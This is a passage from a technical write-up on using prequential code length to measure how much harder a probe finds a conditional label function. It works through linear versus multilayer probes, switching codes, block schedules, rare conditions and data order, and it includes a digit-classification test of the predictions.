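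Earlier training can also lengthen the code for a condition. Suppose the counter for sequels begins with 64 agreements left over from training on unconditional labels. The first flipped label then takes 7.0 bits, and 64 flipped labels take exactly 128 bits in total, compared with 3.8 for a fresh counter. Another 64 unconditional labels would take only half a bit. Reznik studies this problem for compressors that start with counts from other data. When the old data do not match the new, using the counts from a long training sequence at full weight is far worse than starting without them, and the best remedy is to scale them down. Across ten English texts, scaling gave shorter codes than either discarding the old counts or using them in full. A network that has already learned to apply g everywhere may similarly need more bits to learn an exception.

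Some inefficiency is unavoidable for any learner with limited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same data can look random or structured depending on the observer's computing power. Its standard example is a pseudorandom generator, whose output no feasible algorithm can distinguish from randomness without the secret key. If such a generator with a 128-bit key picked the reviews to flip, a learner with unlimited computing power could try every key, and the condition would add about 132 bits. For any practical learner, the flips would look random and the gap would be about 345 bits.

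One can estimate how inefficient a real probe is by training it on artificial representations like those in this example, where the ideal gap is known. Raising the number of candidate properties from a thousand to a million should lengthen an ideal code by only 10 bits. If the probe's gap grows by hundreds of bits instead, most of that growth comes from how the probe searches.

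## How the probe's architecture and capacity change the answer

Some probes cannot compute a conditional function, no matter how many labels they train on. So with the same representation and labels, the code-length gap can level off under one probe and grow without limit under another.

### A flip that a linear probe cannot learn

Suppose the representation of each film review has two coordinates, each 0 or 1, with g for the review's sentiment and c for whether the film is a sequel. The condition flips the labels of sequels, so the conditional label is the exclusive-or of g and c. A linear probe computes a score z = w₁g + w₂c + b and gives the label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The table shows how many bits each conditional label takes after a linear probe has finished training, assuming half of the reviews in each group are positive.

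| g | c | Product gc | Conditional label | Bits if half the films are sequels | Bits if 10% are sequels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.32 |
| Average | | | | 1 | 0.47 |

A linear probe can't fit all four rows because its scores always satisfy z(1,1) = z(1,0) + z(0,1) − z(0,0). If the first three rows get the scores −m, m and m, the last gets 3m, even though its label is 0. This probe classifies three rows correctly, but it is more confident in its one mistake than in its correct answers, and its code is longer than the uniform code. If half the films are sequels, the best linear probe gives every label a probability of 1/2. If 10% are sequels, the best linear probe follows g and ignores c, which takes 0.469 bits per label.

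A multilayer probe needs only two hidden units. The expression ReLU(g + c) − 2 ReLU(g + c − 1), where ReLU(x) is the larger of x and 0, equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four rows. The expression g + c − 2gc takes the same values, so a linear probe can also learn the labels if the representation has a third coordinate for the product gc.

Suppose the unconditional labels take 30 bits with a linear probe and 60 with a small multilayer one, and the multilayer probe needs 300 bits for the conditional labels before it predicts them almost perfectly. With 10% sequels, the gap between the conditional and unconditional code lengths after 2,000 labels is about 940 bits for the linear probe and 240 for the multilayer one. After 10,000 labels, the linear probe's gap is about 4,700 bits and the multilayer probe's is still 240. Both figures are correct, but the linear probe's gap is larger mostly because a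 linear probe cannot compute an exclusive-or.

### When the network has already combined the features

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how an ordinary network layer can make an exclusive-or linearly readable without being trained to. Newgas trained networks with 1,000 ReLU units and a linear readout to compute whether both inputs were on for every pair of 100 binary inputs, with three inputs on at a time. Almost every unit ended up with a substantial positive or negative weight for every input, in no discernible pattern. For any two inputs, the units therefore fall into four classes by the signs of their two weights. These classes respond differently enough that a linear readout can produce any truth table for the two inputs, including exclusive-or.

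With the typical weights that Newgas gives (0.1 and −0.25, with an offset of 0.05), the exclusive-or is 6.67 times the response of the two mixed-sign classes minus 13.3 times the response of the class with two negative weights. Reading out one input alone needs no weight larger than 4. A probe that starts from small weights will usually need more labels to reach the larger ones, so an exclusive-or can be linearly readable and still have a longer code than either of its inputs. When ten or more inputs were on at a time, some of the networks just added the two inputs, and no linear probe can recover the exclusive-or from their sum.

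The evidence from language models is mixed. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could decode the exclusive-or of unrelated features, such as whether a statement begins with "Alice" and whether it contains "not". A commenter who tried something similar on another model got over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their exclusive-or. Another found that probes on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. A linear probe can reach 75% by answering 1 whenever either feature is present, so accuracy at or below that level is no evidence that a model represents the exclusive-or.

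One explanation in the discussion is that a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. A probe could use this difference to predict the exclusive-or even if the model does not use the exclusive-or itself. If the difference is small compared with the features, the probe again needs large weights and probably many labels.

Researchers often train a linear and a multilayer probe on the same activations to test whether a network encodes a property linearly. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does this for each layer of several language models. Its linear probe is a ridge regression, whose outputs are not probabilities, so measuring code length would require a softmax probe instead.

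A small multilayer probe can also fail. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies vectors that make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, the vector worked, but applying the model's output matrix to the model's activations did not reveal the answer. A probe with 1,024 hidden units recovered the answer in five of the ten. In other cases, steering succeeded 46 to 90% of the time although no decoder found the answer. The network may therefore contain the information even if every probe tried gives a long code.

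### Stability across ten probes

Voita and Titov conclude that code length, unlike accuracy, does not depend on the probe's settings. They repeated their comparison of real and random part-of-speech tags using ten probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. The table gives code lengths in kilobits for six of these probes, on the layer just above ELMo's lowest.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
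|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 88 | 477 | 389 |
| 1 | 250 | 87 | 574 | 487 |
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 790 | 700 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 96 | 515 | 419 |
| 2 | 250 | 91 | 582 | 491 |
| 2 | 50 | 93 | 781 | 688 |

All ten probes gave the real tags a much shorter code than the random tags. The real tags still had the shorter code with every probe on the lowest layer, where eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags. The code length of the real tags also varied little, staying between 87 and 96 kilobits.

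The difference, which has the same form as a code-length gap, ranges from 389 to 700 kilobits depending on the probe. Almost all of this variation comes from the random tags, because memorising them with a narrow probe takes many more bits. The variational code varies less. For the random tags, it takes 468 to 473 kilobits with any probe of at least 250 units per layer, but up to 648 kilobits with narrower probes.

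For conditional labels, these results suggest that multilayer probes will often agree on the sign of the gap but may differ a lot on its size. The results don't show what happens with a linear probe, because all ten probes have at least one hidden layer. Part-of-speech tags are also easy to learn, since most words nearly always have the same tag. If every probe can learn a target quickly, its code length will hardly depend on the probe, whereas a flip may be easy for one probe and impossible for another.

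### Does a strong enough probe settle the matter?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues against limiting the probe at all. It treats probing as estimating the mutual information between the label T and the representation R. A probe's errors can only raise its expected cross-entropy, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the best estimate, whatever its size.

The paper then uses the data-processing inequality, which says that no computation on data can add information about something else. A network computes R from the sentence S, so R has at most as much information about T as S does:

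I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).

But if no two sentences have the same representation, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its representation R. The inequality then also holds in the other direction, so the two amounts are equal. The representations of BERT, a 2018 language model, therefore contain exactly as much information about a word's part of speech as the original sentence does. The argument does not require the network to have been trained.

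The argument also applies to conditional functions. If g and c are both functions of the review, the review determines the conditional label as completely as the unconditional one. A perfect probe would eventually predict both without error, and the only gap between them would come from the labels it needed to learn each one.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* acknowledges that information is easier to extract from some representations than from others, and calls for a rigorous definition of this "ease of extraction". Counting a probe's layers would not be enough, because a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any function on a bounded range.

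The paper's experiments show that ease of extraction matters even with strong probes. Each estimate came from the best of 50 deep probes with random settings. The experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's representations contain at least as much information about the tags as fastText's, since they identify the word. But BERT left less uncertainty about the tags in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits per tag remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The paper attributes such results to the limited training data.

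The objection is correct that a short code does not show that one representation contains more information than another. The code-length gap is still a valid measure of how many bits a stated learner needs, but the choice of learner needs a justification. If the question is what a new linear output layer on a frozen network would learn, a linear probe is the natural choice. Fine-tuning all the layers can create new combinations of features, so a multilayer probe is probably a better, though still imperfect, stand-in for it.

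### Switching between probes as data accumulate

In the example above, the linear probe may well predict the first few dozen conditional labels better, but the multilayer probe predicts later ones almost perfectly. The switching code of Li and colleagues can use both. Alice and Bob train K probes side by side, give them equal weights at first, and do the following for each label:

1. Average the probes' predictions according to their weights and encode the label with the result.
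2. Multiply each probe's weight by the probability it gave to the actual label, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Take a small share of every weight and divide it equally among all the probes.
4. Train all the probes on the label.

The third step makes switching possible. Without it, a probe that predicted the early labels badly could have so little weight that it would take a long time to recover. The share is (m − 1)/t after t labels, where m is a setting chosen in advance, so switching becomes less likely as data accumulate.

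If the best sequence of probes has m − 1 switches, using this code instead of knowing that sequence beforehand adds at most

m log₂ K + (m − 1) log₂(n/(m − 1)) bits.

The first term covers the choice of probes and the second covers when to switch. With eight probes, one switch and 2,000 labels, the total is about 17 bits. In the example, this is far less than the hundreds of bits the switch would save. (The bound covers only the choice among the probes, not the bits each probe needs to learn.)

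Li and colleagues used the code to compare pretrained image networks on 19 data sets, with probes ranging from linear to seven hidden layers. When they ranked six networks by accuracy, a ResNet-50 trained with labels came third with linear probes and fifth with multilayer ones. The switching code, which gives a single ranking, put it sixth, although the differences among the bottom four networks were not statistically significant.

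The chosen probe depth also varied between tasks. The code mostly used probes with at most one hidden layer for recognising the object in a photograph (Caltech101), whichever network supplied the representation, but mostly used two to seven hidden layers for counting objects in a CLEVR image. A conditional function requires the probe to combine features, so it may be more like counting. On a data set of tissue images, a network trained from scratch overtook a linear probe on pretrained representations after only 150,000 examples, but deeper probes still benefited from pretraining.

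Measurements of a code-length gap with this method should use the same set of probes and the same switching rule for both label sets, so that the whole mixture is the learner. The mixture weights are also worth plotting. If they shift to multilayer probes on the conditional labels but stay on the linear probe on the unconditional ones, the representation probably encodes g linearly but does not encode the conditional function linearly.

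### Training recipes

Two probes with the same architecture can also have very different code lengths if their training differs. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, measured this for networks trained directly on images. They started with a version of the VGG image network that updates on each new batch and keeps revisiting earlier examples. Its code length for the CIFAR10 labels was 32,400 nats, or 46.7 kilobits. They then added three techniques:

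- Weight standardisation, which normalises the weights of the convolutional layers, saved 5,900 nats by itself.
- Forward calibration saved 600. It rescales the network's confidence by a single number, which Alice and Bob adjust on each batch after encoding it but before training on it.
- Label smoothing, which trains the network to leave a little probability for the other classes, saved 300.

Together, the three techniques reduced the code length to 23,300 nats, saving 13.1 kilobits, or about 0.26 bits per label. On CIFAR-100, they reduced it from 103,400 to 89,100 nats.

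Bornschein and colleagues report a best code length for CIFAR10 of 22,100 nats (31.9 kilobits), 30% shorter than the 45.3 kilobits Blier and Ollivier found with a similar network. The final test error fell only from 6.7% to 5.8%. Comparing a conditional code length from one of these papers with an unconditional one from the other would mostly measure progress in training methods.

Retraining from scratch for every block, as in the standard procedure, usually gave longer codes than continuing from earlier weights with the same amount of compute. The exception was CIFAR-100 with a very large amount of compute. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that a network that continues from earlier weights generalises less well than one trained from scratch on all the data.

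The training recipe can also change the gap between the conditional and unconditional code lengths. Forward calibration probably helps most when a probe is overconfident after a few labels, and overconfidence adds the most bits on rare flips, so calibration may shorten the conditional code more than the unconditional one. A learning rate chosen to give the unconditional labels the shortest code may be a poor choice for the conditional labels and make the gap look too large. Trying the same settings on both sets of labels makes the comparison fairer.

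Some differences in code length persist across architectures. In another experiment, Bornschein and colleagues superimposed three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and used the red digit as the label. Networks that received only the red channel did about as well on held-out images as networks that also received the others, but their codes were about 300 nats (433 bits) shorter. Most of the difference arose in the first 2,000 of 100,000 examples. The red-only networks had the shortest code with all three architectures tested, including a simple multilayer network. Irrelevant inputs can add hundreds of bits with little effect on final performance, which is a reason to give the probe the same representation for both label sets.

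### Comparison with an untrained network

A linear probe may be able to learn a flip because the network learned to combine g and c during training, or because random layers happen to combine them. Measuring the gap again on an untrained network with the same architecture can distinguish these explanations.

Voita and Titov ran this kind of comparison on seven linguistic tasks, using the version of ELMo with random weights above the lowest layer. For labelling grammatical phrases, the code took 1,149 kilobits on the lowest layer, 1,081 on the first contextual layer with random weights, and 570 on that layer with trained weights, so the random layer provided little of the improvement. For deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the code took 60 kilobits on the lowest layer and 51 on the trained layer, but the random layer increased it to 65.

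The LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* used a different baseline, shuffling the weights within each of LLaMA-2-13B's parameter arrays. This preserves the values of the weights but destroys what the model has learned. A linear probe on the shuffled model could still decode whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but its accuracy on their exclusive-or was no better than 75%. That suggests that training made the exclusive-or readable in this case. However, there were only about 2,400 training statements for a representation of 5,120 numbers. Some probes on the shuffled model scored below 50%, and the post describes a rerun with 10,000 inputs to check this.

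A comparison of trained and untrained networks should include both code lengths as well as the gap between them. If the gap is 300 bits on the trained network and 310 on the untrained one, training has hardly changed how much harder the conditional function is to learn, even if both codes have become much shorter. A gap near zero on the untrained network may only mean that the probe learned neither function.

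### A procedure for reporting the gap

1. Choose a small family of probes before computing any code lengths, and fix the training recipe for each. A reasonable family would be a linear probe, two probes with one hidden layer of different widths, and one with two hidden layers.
2. Test every probe on artificial representations with separate coordinates for g and c, and again with a coordinate for their product. This shows which of the probes can learn a flip.
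3. Report both code lengths, the gap and the final test losses for every probe, together with a random-condition control.
4. If you report only the shortest code for a label set, add log₂ K bits for a choice among K probes, because Bob has to know which one Alice used. Count every hyperparameter setting as a separate probe.
5. Repeat the measurements on an untrained network with the same architecture.

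The fourth step adds only 2 bits for four probes and 8 bits for 250 settings. If Alice chooses from the same family for both label sets, these bits cancel in the gap. But they only account for choosing the shortest code for each label set. Choosing the probe that gives the largest gap is still not legitimate, since that choice depends on both label sets and can exaggerate the difference by any amount, so all the gaps should be reported.

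The sign of the gap may also differ between probes. Suppose g is the exclusive-or of two coordinates, and half the films follow a second rule, h, which depends on a separate coordinate. The features are independent, and both label sets are balanced. A linear probe can't learn g, so each unconditional label takes 1 bit. It can learn h, which gives the correct conditional label for 75% of the reviews, so each conditional label takes 0.811 bits. Over 2,000 labels, the gap is about −380 bits. A multilayer probe can learn g, but for the conditional labels it also has to learn h and when to use it, so its gap will probably be positive. The conditional function is easier for a probe that can only use features linearly and harder for one that can combine them, so an average of the two gaps would not describe either probe.

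## How data order, block boundaries and rare conditions change the answer

Even with the probe fixed, the code-length gap can change when Alice sends the same labels in a different order. This can happen even if the examples are independent draws, which makes every order equally likely. For some models, order makes no difference. The counting model from the background section, for example, takes 6.17 bits to encode seven 1s and one 0 wherever the 0 comes, because the total depends only on how often each label occurs.

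Retraining in blocks makes the total depend on the order of the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob update the counts only once, after the fourth label. The first four labels take 4 bits, because the model gives each a probability of 1/2. If the 0 is among them, the last four take 2.34 bits, for a total of 6.34. If the 0 comes later, the model gives it a probability of only 1/6, and the total is 7.37 bits.

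When a probe is trained by gradient descent, the code length depends on data order even without blocks, because the probe's weights depend on the sequence of updates. In any order, the probe predicts each label before training on that example. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* notes that random shuffling adds variance to the code length but leaves its expected value unchanged. Whitney and colleagues warn that this variance can be large on small data sets, so they define their version of the code length as an average over many sampled data sets.

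### The first exceptions

Data order matters more for conditional functions, because a few labels can account for much of their code length. Suppose 1% of film reviews are of sequels, and the condition flips their labels. The probe may have learned the unconditional rule well by the time it reaches the first few sequels, and so be confident in the wrong label. If it gives the true label a probability of 0.001, encoding that label takes 9.97 bits, about as many as encoding 6,900 labels to which it gives a probability of 0.999. If the same review had come first, its label would have taken 1 bit under the uniform code.

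Smoothing the predictions limits how many bits a surprising label can take. For example, Alice and Bob can replace every predicted probability p with 0.98p + 0.01, which gives the uniform prediction a 2% weight. The surprising label then takes 6.51 bits instead of 9.97, but each correctly predicted label takes 0.016 bits instead of 0.001.

For a probe that never learns the condition, 10,000 conditional labels take 1,011 bits without smoothing and 809 with it. The smoothed length is almost exactly the minimum for such a probe, because the smoothing happens to suit a condition rate of 1%. But smoothing also lengthens the code for the unconditional labels from 14 bits to 159, so the gap between the two label sets falls from about 1,000 bits to about 650. The amount of smoothing is therefore part of the learner and has to be the same for both label sets.

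Calibration, which rescales the probe's confidence by a single number, can also help. For block-wise codes, Bornschein and colleagues hold out 10% of the labels already sent and tune this number on them. This works less well for a rare condition. After 100 labels, the calibration set has ten, and if 1% of labels belong to sequels, there is a 90% chance that none of those ten does. A single scale also can't make the probe less confident about sequels without making it less confident about everything else.

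### A condition that needs sixty examples

Suppose 100 of 10,000 reviews are of sequels, and the probe needs to train on 60 sequels to learn the condition. The standard schedule roughly doubles the training set at each boundary, and its last boundary before the end is at 5,000 labels. The probe that encodes the second half has therefore trained on only about 50 sequels. A probe trained on all the data would learn the condition, but there would be no labels left for it to encode, so the code length is the same as if the condition were impossible to learn.

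We can estimate the effect by assuming that the probe has already learned the unconditional rule. Until it learns the condition, it assigns every label a 1% chance of being flipped, so encoding takes an average of 0.081 bits per label. Afterwards it makes no errors. If the sequels are evenly spaced, the sixtieth comes at label 6,000. The table shows the gap for different schedules.

| Growth of the training set at each boundary | First boundary with at least 60 sequels | Gap in bits | Combined size of all training sets |
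|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | None | 808 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 6,667 | 539 | 20,000 |
| 25% | 6,400 | 517 | 40,000 |
| 10% | 6,209 | 502 | 100,000 |
| Retraining after every label | 6,000 | 485 | 50 million |

With doubling, 323 of the 808 bits, or 40%, come from the block boundaries. Growing by 50% instead of doubling removes most of this excess but takes twice the compute. Adding boundaries at 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 to the doubling schedule reduces the gap to 485 bits but takes four times the compute.

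Marty and colleagues also use exponentially growing blocks, because the loss usually changes steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training data. But with a rare condition, the loss may fall suddenly once the probe has enough examples.

The doubling schedule can make the gap smaller on a larger data set. With 12,000 reviews, the last boundary is at 6,000, where the probe has just enough sequels, so the gap is 485 bits instead of 808. A study of how the gap changes with sample size should therefore keep the boundaries fixed and add new ones at the end.

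In a random order, the first 5,000 reviews contain 50 sequels on average, with a standard deviation of 5. About 3% of orders put at least 60 there, which gives a gap of about 480 bits. If the probe needed 50 sequels instead of 60, roughly half of the orders would give a gap of about 430 bits and the rest would give 808. The average would be near 600 bits, far from the result of any typical order.

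Updating the probe on every new batch avoids most of the delay. In Bornschein and colleagues' plots for CIFAR-100, kinks in the cumulative loss mark the block boundaries. Just after each boundary, a network fine-tuned in blocks predicted about as well as one updated continually, which suggests that the network fine-tuned in blocks falls behind mainly between boundaries.

But the continual learner has to revisit old examples. When Bornschein and colleagues limited how many it could store, the codes became much longer. Keeping a random sample of past examples was worse than keeping the most recent ones, perhaps because with a random sample the learner never revisits some examples. If only 100 examples meet the condition, losing a few of them could matter a lot.

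### Changing the condition rate

Enriched sampling also gives the probe more sequels. The next table varies the condition rate and keeps the earlier assumptions, with 10,000 labels and the doubling schedule. Until the probe learns the condition, it assigns flips a probability equal to their actual rate.

| Condition rate | Sequels the last probe has trained on | Labels sent before a probe has learned the condition | Gap in bits |
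|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | Never learned | 114 |
| 1% | 50 | Never learned | 808 |
| 10% | 500 | 625 | 293 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 160 | 160 |

The gap rises and then falls as the condition becomes more common. It is smallest when the condition holds for 0.1% of examples. At that rate the probe learns nothing about the condition, but there are only ten exceptions to encode. The gap is not much larger at 50%, where the probe does learn the condition. A small gap for a rare condition is therefore not evidence that the condition is easy to learn.

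Enrichment also changes the question. With retraining after every label, learning the condition takes 485 bits at a rate of 1% and 120 bits at 50%, even though the probe needs 60 sequels in both cases. When flips are common, the probe expects them, so each one takes fewer bits, and fewer ordinary reviews come between them. (In practice the probe may also need more than 60 sequels when ordinary reviews dominate its training.)

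A sample enriched with examples of the rare condition helps test whether a representation makes the condition easy to learn. To measure how many bits the condition adds to data in which it is rare, the condition must occur in the sample at its natural rate.

Enrichment only works if it adds new reviews of sequels. Discarding ordinary reviews until the 100 sequel reviews make up 10% of the data leaves 1,000 reviews, and the last probe still trains on about 50 sequel reviews. Duplicating the sequel reviews doesn't help either, because the probe can memorise the copies.

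### Rules for a small share of the inputs

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* divides the inputs into groups that don't overlap and gives a general result for rules that apply to only one group. If that group makes up a share π of the inputs, and learning the rule lowers the group's loss by Δ bits per label, the average loss over all inputs falls by πΔ, because the average weights each group by its share.

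In the film example, learning the condition saves 6.64 bits on each sequel, or 0.066 bits per label on average. The total saving is 0.081 bits per label, because the probe also stops assigning a 1% probability to a flip on the other reviews, which account for about 18% of the total. The result assumes that learning the rule doesn't change the loss on other groups, which is not quite true if the probe previously assigned some probability to a flip in those groups.

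Excess description length is the code length minus n times the final test loss. According to the paper, a low value doesn't rule out a large improvement on a rare group. If sequels make up 1% of the examples, a probe could go from always being wrong about them to always being right, and its overall accuracy would rise only from 99% to 100%.

### Functions with many branches

A conditional function may also have many branches, such as a different labelling rule for each of 100 film studios. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* models this case on the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to collect a complete set of coupons. Each example belongs to one of K equally common branches, and one example is enough to learn a branch. A label takes L_low bits if its branch has already been learned and L_low + Δ bits if the branch is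 new.

After n examples, about e^(−n/K) of the branches are still unknown. The expected code length is therefore

L ≈ n L_low + KΔ(1 − e^(−n/K)).

The final test loss is L_low + Δe^(−n/K), so the expected excess is

excess ≈ KΔ(1 − e^(−n/K)) − nΔe^(−n/K).

For 100 branches and Δ = 5 bits, this gives the following values.

| Labels sent | Code length above n L_low, in bits | Excess, in bits | Excess per label |
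|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 197 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 316 | 132 | 1.32 |
| 179 | 417 | 267 | 1.49 |
| 500 | 497 | 480 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |

Both quantities approach KΔ = 500 bits, so in the long run both are proportional to the number of branches, K. With little data, the excess is small because the learner does not yet know most branches and its test loss is still high. The excess per label peaks at about 1.79K (179) examples, when 17% of the branches are still unknown according to the paper's formula. Collecting all 100 branches takes 519 examples on average, so the peak comes well before complete coverage, although the paper places it near that point.

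Block-wise coding adds to these figures because the learner keeps making errors in a new branch until the next boundary. With boundaries at 25, 50, 100 and so on up to 1,600 labels, the total rises from 500 bits to about 730.

The paper presents its toy models as conceptual illustrations. A real probe usually needs several examples of each branch, and it may transfer what it learns from one branch to another. Real branches also differ in frequency, so the probe may still not have learned the rarest ones long after the average loss has levelled off.

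### The catch-up phenomenon

A learner that can represent a switch often predicts worse than a plain one at first, because it has more to learn, but better later. This leads to the catch-up phenomenon, which *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) illustrates with the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicts each character from the previous character, and the other from the previous two. The second has many more probabilities to estimate, and after the first 100,000 characters its code is about 40,000 bits longer. It predicts better from then on, but its total code length does not catch up until about character 310,000.

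At that point, the two totals are equal, although the richer model needed 40,000 fewer bits to encode the last 210,000 characters. Someone who compared only the totals would miss this difference and conclude that the models were equally good.

The same can happen with the film reviews. Suppose a switching learner uses 100 more bits than a plain one over the first 6,000 labels, then learns the condition and saves 0.081 bits per label. The two totals become equal at about label 7,240. At label 7,000 the switching learner's total is still higher, even though it has predicted better than the plain learner for 1,000 labels.

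An early lead in code length can also persist, as in the coloured-digit experiment by Bornschein and colleagues from the previous section. With enough data, all the networks predicted almost equally well, but the red-only networks still had a total code length 300 nats shorter. If we treat that difference as evidence about which model is right, the odds in their favour are about e³⁰⁰ to 1.

Ordinary Bayesian averaging of the models' predictions doesn't solve the problem. With two models and equal initial weights, the average takes at most 1 bit more than the better model's total. But on the novel, its predictions stay close to the simpler model's until the totals cross. Van Erven and colleagues solve this by putting the prior on sequences of models instead of single models. Their code starts to follow the richer model almost as soon as that model predicts better. The switching code of Li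 and colleagues in the previous section applies the same idea to probes.

Plotting the cumulative difference in code length against the number of labels helps in interpreting a gap. The curve's height is the number of extra bits so far, and its slope is the current difference per label. If the curve has become flat, the conditional labels are no longer harder to predict, even if the total gap is large.

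### Measuring the gap over several orders

1. Draw several random orders of the inputs without using the labels. If Alice sorted the reviews by label, the order itself would tell Bob most of what he needs to know.
2. For each order, compute both code lengths with the same block boundaries, initial weights and random seeds.
3. Subtract the two code lengths within each order, average the differences, and use their spread to calculate a confidence interval.
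4. Report the code length separately for inputs where the condition holds and where it does not, along with how many inputs of the first kind each probe trained on.

The next table shows hypothetical results for five orderings of the 1,600 reviews from the earlier block-wise coding example, where the code lengths were 500 and 840 bits.

| Order | Unconditional | Conditional | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
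| 1 | 512 | 851 | 339 |
| 2 | 478 | 822 | 344 |
| 3 | 530 | 878 | 348 |
| 4 | 495 | 829 | 334 |
| 5 | 485 | 820 | 335 |
| Mean | 500 | 840 | 340 |

The 95% interval for the mean gap is 340 ± 7 bits. If each label set had used its own five orders, with the same spread in code lengths, the interval would be about ± 33 bits. Using the same orders for both label sets narrows the interval because an order that makes the unconditional rule hard to learn usually makes the conditional one hard to learn too. This may help less with neural probes in long runs, since two probes that start with identical weights diverge once their labels differ.

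This interval covers variation from the order and the seeds, but not from the choice of reviews. In the example with 10,000 reviews, every order contains the same 100 sequels. A new sample of that size would contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the probe never learns the condition, this variation alone gives the gap a standard deviation of 66 bits. A claim about film reviews in general therefore needs several independent samples. The gaps can form two clusters when a block boundary falls close to the point where the probe learns the condition. If they do, it is better to report both clusters and how often each occurs than a mean with a symmetric interval.

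Computing code length separately for sequels and for the other reviews shows whether the probe learned the condition at all. In the 10,000-label example with the doubling schedule, the 100 sequels account for 664 of the 808 bits and the other 9,900 reviews for 144. On the last block, the loss on sequels is still 6.64 bits per label, even though the average over all labels is only 0.081. That block contains only about 50 sequels, so their average loss is noisy for a single data order and should also be averaged over several orders.

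## Tests of whether code length predicts what networks learn

Predicting from a large code-length gap that a network will not learn a conditional function assumes that training tends to favour functions with shorter codes. Testing this assumption requires measuring the code length of each candidate rule and determining which rule a network uses after training on data that fit more than one of them. The coloured-digit experiment by Marty and colleagues is the most relevant here because one of its candidate rules switches between environments.

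### A digit task with a switching rule

The images come from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST with 280,000 digits. Marty and colleagues gave the label 1 to digits from 5 upwards and 0 to the rest, then flipped a random share of the labels. They assigned each image at random to one of two environments and coloured the digit according to its environment and its label:

| Environment | Label 0 | Label 1 |
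|---|---|---|
| First | Green | Red |
| Second | Red | Green |

The watermark, a pattern of 32 binary pixels, identifies the environment, because the two environments' banks of patterns do not overlap.

If the two environments are equally common, neither the colour nor the watermark alone gives any information about the label. Together they determine it exactly, because the colour depends on the label after the random flips. The resulting rule is a conditional function of the kind that flips a label: "red means 1, unless the watermark belongs to the second environment, in which case red means 0". A rule based on the digit's shape needs no condition, but it can't predict which labels were flipped.

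Marty and colleagues studied two versions of the task in detail. The first has no watermarks and no flipped labels, and a quarter of the images come from the second environment. Colour alone gives the right label 75% of the time, and shape gives it every time. This version tests when networks give up colour, the easy feature, for shape, the reliable one. In the second version, the environments are equally common, 15% of the labels are flipped, and each bank has 50 patterns. Shape gives the right label 85% of the time. The switching rule can reach 100%, but the network has to memorise 100 patterns and learn to combine them with the colour.

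### Predicting the switching point

Marty and colleagues measured each rule's learning cost, with the final model as the reference, on separate data in which they shuffled all features except those the rule uses. (For the switching rule, colour and watermark have to stay together.) The total for N labels of the original task is then

total = learning cost + N × loss per label on the original task.

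The rule with the smallest total is the one they expect a network to use after training on N examples. For fully trained versions of the two rules, the switch from shape to colour and watermark should come at

N = (cost of switching rule − cost of shape rule) / (loss of shape rule − loss of switching rule).

The share of flipped labels determines how many bits the switching rule can save per label. The shape rule's loss can't go below 0.286 bits per label with 5% flipped, or 0.469 with 10%, while the switching rule's loss can approach zero in both cases. If the number of bits needed to learn each rule stayed the same, going from 5% to 10% would make the switch happen after 39% fewer labels. A larger bank of watermarks increases the number of bits needed to learn the switching rule and should delay the switch.

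A network can also learn a rule partially, at a lower learning cost but with a higher loss. Marty and colleagues therefore included intermediate versions of each rule and used whichever gave the smallest total. This turns out to have a simple interpretation. Let ℓ(m) be the loss per label after training on m examples. The version trained on n examples has the total

[ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(n) − n ℓ(n)] + N ℓ(n).

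If the loss keeps falling and is the same on the shuffled data as on the original task, this expression is smallest at n = N. The terms in ℓ(N) outside the sum then cancel, leaving ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(N), the prequential code length of N labels under that rule. The predicted switch is the point where the two rules' cumulative code lengths cross.

### Predicted and observed switches

For the other half of the test, Marty and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on the original task, using data sets of many sizes. They repeated the training ten times for each size up to 500 examples and three times for each larger size. To find out which features a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. The observed switching point is the data set size at which the drop for one feature overtakes the drop for the other.

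In both versions of the task, networks switched rules where the code lengths predicted. In the watermark version, networks relied most on shape with a moderate amount of data, then relied on it less as they adopted the switching rule. More data therefore led networks to a rule that can fail in a new environment, and Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data could sometimes keep a network on the more robust rule. The networks switched gradually, whereas the calculation predicts an abrupt switch. Near the switching point, a network can partly use both rules, but the calculation includes no candidate that mixes them.

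Marty and colleagues then varied the share of flipped labels, the balance between environments and the size of the watermark banks. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a Pearson correlation of 0.976. According to the paper's main text, larger banks delay the switch, but a figure caption states that they make it happen earlier. The caption is probably wrong, because the formula above matches the main text.

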